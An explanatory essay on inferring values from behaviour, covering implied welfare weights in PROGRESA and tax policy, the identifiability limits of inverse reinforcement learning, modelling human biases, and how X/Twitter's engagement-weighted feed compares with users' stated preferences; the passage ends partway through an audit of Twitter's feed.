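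The negative sign is less secure than this interval suggests. The main analysis measures consumption on a logarithmic scale, so 20 extra pesos count as a larger gain for a poorer household. The implied weight for indigenous households became positive when the researchers measured consumption in plain pesos, and also when they used only eligibility decisions instead of the full ranking. In both cases, it was still smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. There is therefore good evidence that larger benefits explain much of the priority given to indigenous households, but only weak evidence that the programme gave their welfare less weight.

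Björkegren and colleagues also tested whether the ranking was consistent with accepting households' own judgement about how to use the money. If a family already divides its money as it thinks best, moving a few pesos from savings to food barely changes its welfare as the family sees it, so a policy based on the family's judgement would give no extra credit for spending on food. They strongly rejected this hypothesis, which they call non-paternalism, because the estimated weight on consumption was well above zero. The ranking therefore fits a policy that put more value on consumption than the households did. In the model, increased consumption accounted for about 45% of the value of helping a household, and simply giving the payments for about 55%. Health and schooling together accounted for less than 1%, although both are among the programme's stated aims.

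Officials may have feared that parents were spending too little on their children. Or they may have favoured needy households for reasons that the five characteristics do not capture. If those households also increased their consumption most, officials' concern about need would appear in the model as a special concern about consumption. Because of this problem, which Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge, the test is better evidence against their simple model of a non-paternalistic policy than it is of what officials thought about parents.

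They describe the residents' values as broadly similar to those implied by the programme, except that residents slightly favoured indigenous households. The similarity is hard to judge, because the confidence intervals for residents' views on income and household size both include zero. Residents also valued children's health much more than the ranking implied. The survey took place more than twenty years after the programme began, so it cannot show whether the ranking matched public opinion at the time.

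### Weights implied by taxes

Economists used similar reasoning on taxes before anyone applied it to PROGRESA. In the usual theory of optimal taxation, an economist chooses welfare weights for people with different incomes and calculates the best tax rates. With inverse-optimum methods, the economist starts from the actual tax rates and calculates which weights would make those rates the best.

Isaak and Jessen (2023), in *A Simulation Method to Calculate Inverse-Optimum Social Marginal Welfare Weights*, state the principle for recovering a government's values from its tax system. If the system is optimal, the cost of giving a group one more euro equals the benefit, weighted by how much the government values money for that group. The cost can differ from one euro because people change how much they work. Suppose an extra euro for low earners costs the government €1.20, because some of them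 work less and pay less tax, while an extra euro for high earners costs €0.60, because they work more and pay more tax. If the tax system is optimal, the government must value a euro for a low earner twice as much as a euro for a high earner. If it valued the low earner's euro more than that, it could do better by moving money from high earners to low earners.

Hendren (2020), in *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights*, estimated weights of this kind for the United States and found that a benefit to the poor had about 1.5 to 2 times the weight of the same benefit to the rich. He explains that the government could turn $1 of benefit to the poor into roughly $1.50 to $2 for the rich by making taxes less progressive. The weights need not mean that Americans, or their government, care twice as much about the poor. Hendren uses them to measure economic efficiency, which does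 not require anyone to think the tax system is fair.

Treating such weights as a government's moral values can produce strange results. Bourguignon and Spadaro (2012) applied the approach to France in *Tax-benefit revealed social preferences* and found that, under some plausible assumptions about how strongly people adjust their work to taxes, the richest taxpayers had a negative weight. This can happen when a tax cut for the rich would increase revenue because they would work so much more. The rich would gain and the government would have more money for everyone else, so the existing tax could be optimal only if a gain to the rich counted as a loss to society. Hardly anybody would defend that as a principle. It seems at least as likely that French officials misjudged how people would respond, or that no one had chosen the taxes to maximise anything.

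Lockwood and Weinzierl's *Positive and Normative Judgments Implicit in U.S. Tax Policy* examines American taxes from 1979 to 2010. They describe the appeal of inferring values from past decisions as "converting a normative decision into a positive inference", where "positive" means factual. But they found the approach harder to use than they had hoped, and argue that their results could be read as undermining its moral relevance.

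Welfare weights concern who counts for more. A policymaker may also care about inequality without favouring any particular group. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study whether past decisions can reveal this attitude. They assume that the policymaker judges a policy by a power mean of the utilities $u_1,\dots,u_n$ that it gives to $n$ people. In its unweighted form, this is

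$$\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

When $p=1$, the power mean is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, the people with the lowest utility count for more. Suppose one policy gives two people utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each. The first policy has the higher ordinary average, 5 to 4. At $p=0.5$ both policies score 4, and below that the second scores higher. A policymaker who chooses the second has therefore revealed a value of $p$ below 0.5. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of such comparisons needed to learn the policymaker's function grows only at a manageable rate, even when some of the judgements contain errors. The proof assumes that a power mean describes how the policymaker judges policies.

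### Why implied values may not be anyone's values

Real decisions often have no single author. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that in a democracy, policies come from a political process that need not maximise any measure of welfare. To produce the PROGRESA score, officials first classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then used a statistical method to approximate this classification from household characteristics. Communities reviewed the resulting lists, which changed a few decisions. None of these steps required anyone to decide how much an indigenous family's welfare should count. The implied weight of −0.174 describes values consistent with the ranking, but perhaps no official ever held those values.

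An official may also have had false beliefs about the effects. PROGRESA's administrators were using the score before the experiment had measured who benefited most. Suppose the screeners at the child-welfare agency from an earlier section think a missed case is 4 times as bad as a needless investigation, so they investigate when they believe the risk is above 20%. But they overestimate every risk by a factor of two, so the families at their cut-off have a true risk of 10%. An analyst who knows the true risk will calculate that they treat a missed case as (1 − 0.1)/0.1, or 9, times as bad. If the agency puts the 9 into its software along with accurate risk estimates, it will investigate many families whom the screeners would have left alone had they known the true risks.

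The choice of outcomes matters too, because the method treats any effect that the analyst leaves out as either zero or worthless. Officials might rank a household that gains 4 in consumption above one that gains 10. If consumption is the only outcome in the model, the first household must have over 2.5 times the weight of the second. But if the first household also gains 8 in schooling, and officials value schooling as much as consumption, its total benefit is 12 and equal weights can explain the ranking. The PROGRESA study leaves out long-term investment, for example. Families may have used the money to buy things that would raise their income years later, and officials may have cared about that.

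Leaving out a characteristic can hide prejudice. If officials favour one race and the analyst lets the weight depend only on income, the results may look like a preference for the income level most common in that race. Björkegren and colleagues therefore recommend including characteristics that raise concerns about bias, as well as those that officials ought to consider. But when two characteristics nearly always occur together, the analyst cannot tell which of them affected the ranking, so adding more does not always help.

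Even a correct estimate can reveal values that the institution should abandon. If an analyst had applied this method to the grades at St George's, with accurate information about how well each applicant would do, it might have shown that the assessors gave less weight to people with non-European names. Software that maximised welfare with those weights might have corrected the assessors' mistaken predictions better than Franglen's program did, but it would have reproduced their prejudices just as closely.

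### Auditing a policy

Björkegren and colleagues mainly propose their method as an audit. The institution calculates which values fit its decisions and compares them with its stated aims or with the views of the people it serves. It can then change the policy where they differ. In *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), they suggest that outside groups could also do this. For example, a charity could audit a plan for distributing vaccines and present the results at a public hearing. The charity would need good evidence about how the vaccine affects different people, which is easiest to get if the government has already run a randomised pilot.

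An audit can also work in the opposite direction, from values to a policy. One calculation kept the number of households helped by PROGRESA the same but ranked them by the residents' values. The model predicts that consumption would rise slightly, missed school would fall from 0.169 to 0.162 days per child each month, and sick days would fall from 0.645 to 0.634. Other calculations kept the original welfare weights but valued only one outcome, which shows which households a programme with a single goal would turn away. A programme that valued only school attendance would have given priority to smaller and richer households over larger and poorer ones.

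*Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a study of policies that trade health against the economy, used inferred values for a more limited purpose. It estimated how much priority each state would have had to give health for its actual policy to be the best one, which made it possible to compare real policies with policies designed by AI for the same priorities. But the researchers emphasise that anyone who uses such a system to design future policy should specify the priorities first instead of inferring them afterwards.

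Officials can audit a policy before it takes effect. When the Mexican government expanded PROGRESA in 2003, it changed the poverty score to give more priority to older and smaller households. Björkegren and colleagues found that under the new score, the implied weight for indigenous households had changed from −0.174 to 0.062, and the extra weight for poorer households had shrunk, with the figure for income moving from −0.190 to −0.072. Officials could have used the results of the earlier experiment to make the same calculation before adopting the new score, and considered whether they meant to give poorer households less of an advantage.

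## Inferring preferences from individual behaviour

An app that suggests routes, meals or evening classes needs information about what its user wants, and the easiest evidence to get is usually the user's past choices. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. An individual's choices at least come from one person, whereas a country's tax system is shaped by many. But people often choose something as a means to something else, and they make mistakes, so a choice does not directly show what someone values.

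### Finding a reward that explains behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives software a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. The software then learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches someone act and tries to infer which reward function they are maximising.

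For a driver, the ingredients are:

- **States:** the situations the driver can be in, such as each junction in a road network.
- **Actions:** what the driver can do in each state, such as turn left or go straight on.
- **Transition probabilities:** how likely each action is to lead to each next state.
- **Reward:** a number $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Joining a motorway has a low reward for someone who hates motorways.
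- **Discount factor:** a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma=0.5$, a reward one step away counts half as much as the same reward now.

A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from following it,

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

starting from state $s$. In the simplest version of the problem, the observer knows everything except the reward, and assumes that the person follows the best policy.

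Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards make an observed policy the best one, and found that there are typically a great many. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, $P_\pi$ the transition probabilities under the observed policy, and $P_a$ the probabilities if the person took action $a$ everywhere. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

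$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the value of each state under the observed policy, so the condition means that no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. As lecture slides from Brown University (2024) point out, $R=0$ satisfies this condition for any policy. If nothing matters to a driver, every route is equally good, including the one she took. The same is true if every state has the same reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward.

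Ng and Russell suggested choosing the candidate reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, but the observed behaviour is no better evidence for the chosen reward than for the remaining candidates. For example, a driver who mildly dislikes motorways and one who is terrified of them may take identical routes.

A designer who only wants to reproduce the behaviour can often ignore this ambiguity. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that software can perform nearly as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, without recovering the expert's reward. Suppose a driver's reward is a weighted sum of two features, driving time and motorway distance, and her trips average 30 minutes and 2 kilometres. Any policy with the same averages has the same value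 to her, whatever the weights are. The method relies on the factual assumption that the list of features includes everything she cares about.

In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say the largest published application they know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences, and reported that the quality of suggested routes improved by 16 to 24%.

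The ambiguity becomes a problem when circumstances change, or when someone uses the reward to judge how well off people are. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's very high tax on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past data could not show directly what a lower one would do. The researchers inferred car owners' preferences from their purchases and sales, then simulated other taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions. The claim about welfare depends on having inferred the right preferences, and many different ones could fit the same purchases.

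### The noisy-choice model

People do not always choose the same thing in the same situation. The usual way to allow for this is the formula that Björkegren and colleagues used for each place in the PROGRESA ranking, with one addition, the number $\beta$:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad P(a)\propto\exp(\beta Q(a)).$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$, counting both its immediate reward and the later rewards it leads to. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At $\beta=0$ they choose at random, and when $\beta$ is large they almost always pick the best one. If $\beta$ is negative, they tend to pick worse actions.

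With two options, dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\beta\,\bigl(Q(A)-Q(B)\bigr).$$

Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time. Since $\ln(0.73/0.27)$ is about 1, $\beta$ times the value gap is about 1. If $\beta=1$, A is better by 1. If $\beta=0.5$, A is better by 2. If $\beta=-1$, B is better by 1 and the person usually picks the worse option. A million more choices between A and B would make the 73% estimate more precise, but they could not show which value of $\beta$ is correct.

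For one person, the difference between a gap of 1 and a gap of 2 is only a matter of units, because A is better either way, but the difference matters when a system serves two people. Suppose Ana picks 19 degrees over 22 on a shared thermostat 73% of the time, and Ben picks 22 over 19 equally often. If $\beta=1$ for both, their preferences are equally strong. But if Ben presses buttons carelessly and his $\beta$ is 0.5, his gap is 2, and a thermostat that maximises their total reward should choose 22. Treating everyone as equally reliable is a factual assumption, and it leads the system to underestimate the strength of careless people's preferences. Adding Ana's reward to Ben's also gives them equal welfare weights, which is a normative assumption.

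The noise has two interpretations. Rawat and Rust compare inverse reinforcement learning with dynamic discrete choice, a branch of economics that separately developed almost the same mathematics. Economists in this tradition assume that people always choose what is best for them, but partly for reasons the researcher cannot see. If these hidden reasons follow a particular probability distribution, the result is the formula above. Some machine-learning methods instead treat the same randomness as error.

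A commuter might catch the train on 73% of days and the bus on the rest. If the bus days are mistakes, an app that books her tickets should always book the train. If she takes the bus when she is meeting a friend near the bus station, the app should ask her before booking. The percentages are the same in both cases, so the designer needs to find out why she takes the bus.

### Enjoying the class or wanting the certificate

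Sequences of choices add another ambiguity, because people do some things for what they lead to. Suppose a woman can attend an evening class or stay at home, and staying at home is worth 0 to her. If she attends, she receives a certificate at the next step. Her discount factor is 0.5 and her $\beta$ is 1.

She may enjoy the class, valuing it at 3, and not care about the certificate. Or she may dislike the class, valuing it at −1, but value the certificate at 8, which makes attending worth $-1+0.5\times 8=3$. Either way, she attends about 95% of the time. But if the college stops giving certificates, the first explanation predicts she will still attend 95% of the time, and the second predicts 27%. An app that recommends classes for enjoyment would also serve her badly if it used the wrong explanation.

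Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a noisy policy in a known environment. Write $\pi(a\mid s)$ for the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s'\mid s,a)$ for the probability that it leads to state $s'$. For any function $v$ that gives each state a number, the reward

$$r(s,a)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

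produces exactly the observed behaviour, and $v(s)$ is then the value of state $s$. The behaviour gives no information about which $v$ is right. Counting gives the same result. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 30 unknown rewards. The three probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the data supply only 20 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free.

Cao and colleagues also prove that if an observer sees behaviour driven by the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, at most one reward fits both sets of behaviour, apart from an added constant that does not affect choices. Suppose a more patient woman, with a discount factor of 0.9, has the same reward function as the first. If they enjoy the class, attending is worth 3 to both. If they want the certificate, attending is worth 3 to the first woman and $-1+0.9\times8$, or 6.2, to the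 more patient one, who will therefore attend more often.

This inference depends on factual assumptions. The two women must want the same things to the same degree, and the observer must know how patient they are, what their actions lead to, and that both choose according to the noisy-choice model with a known $\beta$. The environments or discount factors must also differ enough. If the second woman's discount factor were 0.52, attending would be worth 3.16 to her. Overestimating that figure by 0.1 would make the certificate seem worth 13 instead of 8, and the class −3.5 instead of −1. Cao and colleagues warn of this sensitivity because real estimates always contain error.

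Observers also need to know what people believe. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real probabilities. But the woman may think the certificate will get her a job when it won't. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that inferred beliefs from an assumed preference. Its researchers assumed that a server wants to win the game, and inferred from the direction of the serves what each player believed about the chances of winning. They could infer beliefs because the reward was obvious, which it rarely is outside games.

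Another solution is to fix the reward of one action in every state, which economists call an anchor. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. Readers can always stop, so the researchers set the reward for stopping at 0. This let them distinguish between what readers get from the current chapter and what they hope to get from later ones. But stopping may be worth more to a reader with an exam the next day than to one with nothing else to do. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards. Lee and colleagues used their estimates of what readers enjoy to advise where to place paywalls, and found that charging for the most engaging episodes raised revenue.

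*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the earlier results to much more general sets of states and actions, but behaviour in a fixed environment still does not determine $v$ or the rewards for anything that never happens. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that economists and machine-learning researchers resolve this ambiguity with different normalisations, which are extra conditions that single out one reward.

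*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to choose one of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. This convention makes the answer unique but no more likely to be what the person wants. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead looks for a reward with a simple structure, such as one that is zero almost everywhere. Using this method to infer what someone wants requires the factual assumption that their reward has such a structure, which could be false if they care about many things. When people respond to one another, as in a game, recovering the exact reward can be impossible, so *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims for a reward that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour.

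A designer can sometimes do without the missing information. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data. For example, if staying at home became more pleasant by 1, the value gap would fall from 3 to 2 and attendance would fall to about 88%, whether the woman likes the class or wants the certificate. A designer can check whether the decision depends on the part of the reward that the data do not determine.

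### Planners and rewards

All of these results rely on a known link between what people want and what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could learn without one. They model a person's behaviour as a policy $\pi=p(R)$, where the reward function $R$ represents what the person wants and the planner $p$ is the process that turns $R into behaviour, including all the person's biases. The observer sees only $\pi$.

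Any reward fits some planner. To prove this, take any reward and pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces $\pi$. Consider a man who eats a doughnut every afternoon. At least four explanations fit:

1. He likes doughnuts and chooses sensibly.
2. He hates doughnuts and always chooses what he likes least.
3. He wants nothing, and his planner simply makes him eat a doughnut every afternoon.
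4. He always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and in every situation that is whatever he in fact does.

More data cannot decide between these explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows what the man would do in every situation, so more observation would add nothing. Unlike the ambiguity about the evening class, this one can remain however many environments the observer sees, because explanations like these can cover the new environments too. If the man's reward might be anything at all, then whatever a system does for him, there is some possible reward under which it falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

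Scientists also face countless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer a simple one. This preference is known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument that simplicity doesn't help has three steps:

1. A program that contains a planner and a reward can generate the behaviour by running the planner on the reward. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
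2. A few extra instructions turn a program for the behaviour into a degenerate pair, meaning one like the third or fourth explanation, which merely restates what the person does. For the third, it is enough to add a reward of zero and a planner that always outputs the behaviour.
3. Degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as any pair that fits could be.

A similar argument covers the man who hates doughnuts. Define the planner $-p$ as the one that does for any reward what $p$ would do for the opposite reward, so that $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

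$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds little more than two minus signs. The reversed pair is therefore about as simple as the original, although its reward ranks outcomes in the opposite order. In the noisy-choice model, $\beta=-1$ with a gap of −1 is an example of such a pair.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, one that can briefly express basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum. This assumption is mild, because ordinary programming languages can do either in a line or two. It excludes contrived languages, such as one in which the true explanation of human behaviour is the single character "0" and every other explanation is enormously long.

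Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible account of a person would have to specify every bias and its strength, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, and judgments about that differ between cultures and even within the same person on different occasions. If the claim is wrong, the sensible explanation might be as simple as the degenerate ones, but a preference for simplicity would still not single it out.

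Two explanations that are about equally simple can still differ greatly in prior probability. In the usual mathematical version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. If the sensible explanation is even slightly shorter than its reverse, the difference could be decisive. But the proof does not show which of the two is shorter, and the answer may depend on the programming language.

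Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call their result an instance of Hume's is-ought problem. They also point out that people constantly judge what others want, and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

Some of these assumptions are not normative, despite the name. "He likes doughnuts" and "people usually choose what they like" both appear to be factual claims about psychology. Choices alone cannot test the second claim, and other evidence, such as a smile, helps only if the observer assumes that smiles indicate pleasure. Nearly all knowledge of other people's minds depends on such assumptions, which almost everybody accepts. But suppose the man has resolved to stop eating doughnuts and still eats them. Whether a meal-planning app should treat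 the habit as a taste to satisfy or a lapse to prevent depends partly on what is good for him, which is a normative question.

### Modelling people's mistakes

Ordinary mistakes are a more practical concern for designers than the possibility that users always choose what they hate. The noisy-choice model treats errors as random, so they should average out over many choices, but many human errors go in the same direction every time. Armstrong and Mindermann note that such repeated mistakes bias the inference. If the man buys a doughnut on 90% of the days he passes the bakery, the model with $\beta=1$ estimates a value gap of $\ln 9$, or 2.2, in favour of buying one. If these purchases are mistakes, another year of the same behaviour would make the observer more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

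One remedy is to build a specific bias into the model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe work by Evans and colleagues on people who discount the future roughly hyperbolically. In a simple version, the value of a reward $D$ days away is divided by $1+D$. Suppose a doughnut gives the man a pleasure of 4 today and a harm of 6 tomorrow. At the counter, the harm feels like $6/2 = 3$, so he buys. A week earlier, the pleasure feels like $4/8 = 0.5$ and the harm like $6/9 \approx 0.67$, so he plans not to buy. With an ordinary discount factor, both shrink by the same proportion for each extra day of delay, so he never changes his mind.

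An observer who sees only a man's doughnut purchases would conclude that he wants doughnuts. One who also sees him walk home by a longer route to avoid the bakery can explain both choices with hyperbolic discounting, and estimate the bias and the preferences together. This relies on the factual assumption that people discount in this way, and Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research that supports it. But the model describes a man who wants one thing in advance and another at the counter. Calling the second preference a bias assumes that the earlier one should count for more, which is a normative assumption. It is plausible for doughnuts, but less so for someone who plans to work all weekend and then accepts an invitation from a friend.

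Another remedy is to learn the biases from data. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, had software learn the planner rather than specifying it by hand themselves. As Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies, this also needs an assumption. One version starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit what people do, which assumes that people are not too far from rational. Another trains on tasks where the researchers know the reward, then applies the learned planner to tasks where they do not. This assumes that people make the same kinds of mistake in both, which might be false if, for example, people plan more carefully with their own money than in a laboratory game. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases has significant practical difficulties.

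People's biases can make their preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person standing near a dangerous hole, with a larger reward in one direction than in the other. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from their choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. This helps only if the observer knows that the person is optimistic, since otherwise they might conclude that the person doesn't mind falling in.

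No model of human choice will be exactly right, so Skalse and Abate study how wrong one can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They analyse three standard models, in which people choose perfectly, choose noisily, or maximise reward together with a measure of randomness. For each, they ask whether a small error in the model causes a small or large error in the reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they had already set out to find the exact conditions under which each model tolerates such errors. They also argue that this sensitivity to error matters less to a designer who only wants to imitate people than to one who wants to know what people want.

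The evening class shows how large an error can be. Suppose the observer knows that the certificate is worth 8 to the woman but assumes her discount factor is 0.9 when it is really 0.5. Since attending is worth 3 overall, the observer must set the reward for the class at $3-0.9\times8$, or −4.2, when it is really −1. Her attendance would not reveal the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the same point more generally. If people do not choose as the model assumes, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it may not be their actual reward.

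Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human choice caused large errors in the inferred reward, and better models reduced those errors. They also cite work by Freedman and colleagues on observers who are wrong about which options a person had. A diner who orders salad every day may seem to dislike steak if the observer doesn't know that the restaurant has run out of it. Such mistakes can ruin the inference, but they are among the easiest to correct, because a designer can often record which options were available.

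### Judging welfare by choices alone

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge how well off people are without first separating their preferences from their mistakes. Under their criterion, option A is better for someone than option B if the person never chooses B when A is also available. This must hold in every relevant situation, including those that differ only in presentation, such as which option is the default.

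Suppose an employee can save 6% of her pay for retirement, 3%, or nothing. She keeps the default when it is 6% or 3%, but switches to 3% when it is nothing. She never chooses to save nothing, so by this criterion both 3% and 6% are better for her than nothing. Neither is better than the other, because she has chosen each when both were available. To rank 3% and 6%, a model that inferred a reward would need a theory of why defaults affect her.

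The criterion avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it does not try to infer the reward behind people's choices. But it needs an explicitly normative premise, that those choices ought to guide judgements of people's welfare. If the man in the earlier example really hated doughnuts and always chose what he hated, the criterion would still favour giving him doughnuts.

The criterion also leaves many pairs of options unranked, especially for people who are inconsistent. The person who picks A 73% of the time sometimes picks B, so the criterion doesn't rank the two, whereas the noisy-choice model with a positive $\beta$ ranks A higher. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to discard choices made under a misunderstanding, which can let the criterion rank more pairs. If the employee kept the 3% default only because a misprinted form listed 6% as unavailable, an analyst could ignore that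 choice. Whether the form misled her is a factual question. Discarding her choice for that reason is a normative judgement, though few people would dispute it. Discarding every choice made under temptation would be much more controversial, since people disagree about which pleasures are temptations.

An employer's software could use the criterion to reject a default of saving nothing, but not to choose between defaults of 3% and 6%. That choice would need another basis, or the software could set no default and ask each employee to decide.

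## Checking behaviour against what people say they value

A designer who doubts that people's choices reveal what they value can also ask them what they want and compare their answers with what they do. Social media companies are well placed to do this because they record the clicks and pauses of millions of people and can put a question next to any post. Researchers have made this comparison most often on Twitter, which became X in July 2023.

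### How a feed scores posts

For each post that might appear in someone's feed, X's software estimates how likely that person is to take various actions. The marketing news site PPC Land lists them from code that X released in January 2026. They include liking the post, replying, clicking, watching a video, lingering and blocking the author. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

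$$\text{score}=\sum_k w_k\,P(\text{action }k).$$

Posts with higher scores go nearer the top, and actions such as blocking have negative weights. Twitter published a similar formula in 2023, the first time a major platform had done so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute.

In August 2026 X released more of the code, including the weights. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists the weights as 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, but a 2% chance of liking an insulting political post and a 5% chance of replying to it. Counting only these two actions, the photo scores 0.15 and the insult scores 0.26, so the insult ranks higher. If a reply had the same weight as a like, the photo would score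 about 0.11 and the insult about 0.04.

Behavioural data can show how likely a reply is, but not whether a reply should count ten times as much as a like, so the company has to decide that. It can test different weights on random groups of users and keep those that bring people back most often, but then it has chosen return visits as the objective.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Companies call these actions engagement, and the usual reason for maximising it is that people engage with what they want to see. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that maximising engagement can go wrong even if a platform cares only about making its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips, although the guest who emptied it was hoping the host would take it away.

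In their model, a user has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. Each post is worth $v$ to her while she still wants to be there, and after each one there is a probability $q$ that she wants to continue. For each post she also gives up $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The impulsive self makes no plans. Each post tempts it with probability $p$, and when that happens she moves on to the next post without considering whether to stop.

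A visit therefore has two phases. The first lasts $1/(1-q)$ posts on average, and the reflective self gains $v-W$ from each. In the second, she would like to leave but stays for as long as the posts keep tempting her. This phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ posts on average, and each costs her $W$ and gives her nothing. The expected number of posts $T$ and the expected benefit $S$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

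If the benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app at all. The table shows four possible feeds, with $W=1$.

| Feed | $v$ | $q$ | $p$ | Posts viewed | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Better posts | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| More tempting posts | 2 | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Both better and more tempting | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 6 |

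Better posts and more tempting posts both double the time the user spends, but better posts more than double her benefit, while more tempting posts eliminate it. A company that sees only the length of her visits can't tell which change it has made. If it makes the tempting feed any more tempting, she quits, so the company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

The last row shows that temptation is not always harmful, because she may also value the posts that tempt her. But if the company continues in the same direction, to $v=2.64$ and $p=0.8$, she views 9 posts and her benefit falls to 4.2. The noisy-choice model would not correct for these mistakes, because they all keep her on the app longer.

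Kleinberg and colleagues openly make the normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual preferences. On that assumption, if the reflective self decides whether to open the app, how often someone returns is better evidence of her welfare than how long she stays. This inference would fail for people who open the app out of habit.

### An audit of Twitter's feed

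The model shows that engagement and welfare can diverge, but not whether they do on a real platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

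The chronological feed is a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. If both feeds were equally angry, the anger might reflect a taste for angry accounts. The table gives the algorithm's effect in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied within the chronological feed. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological feed |
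|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

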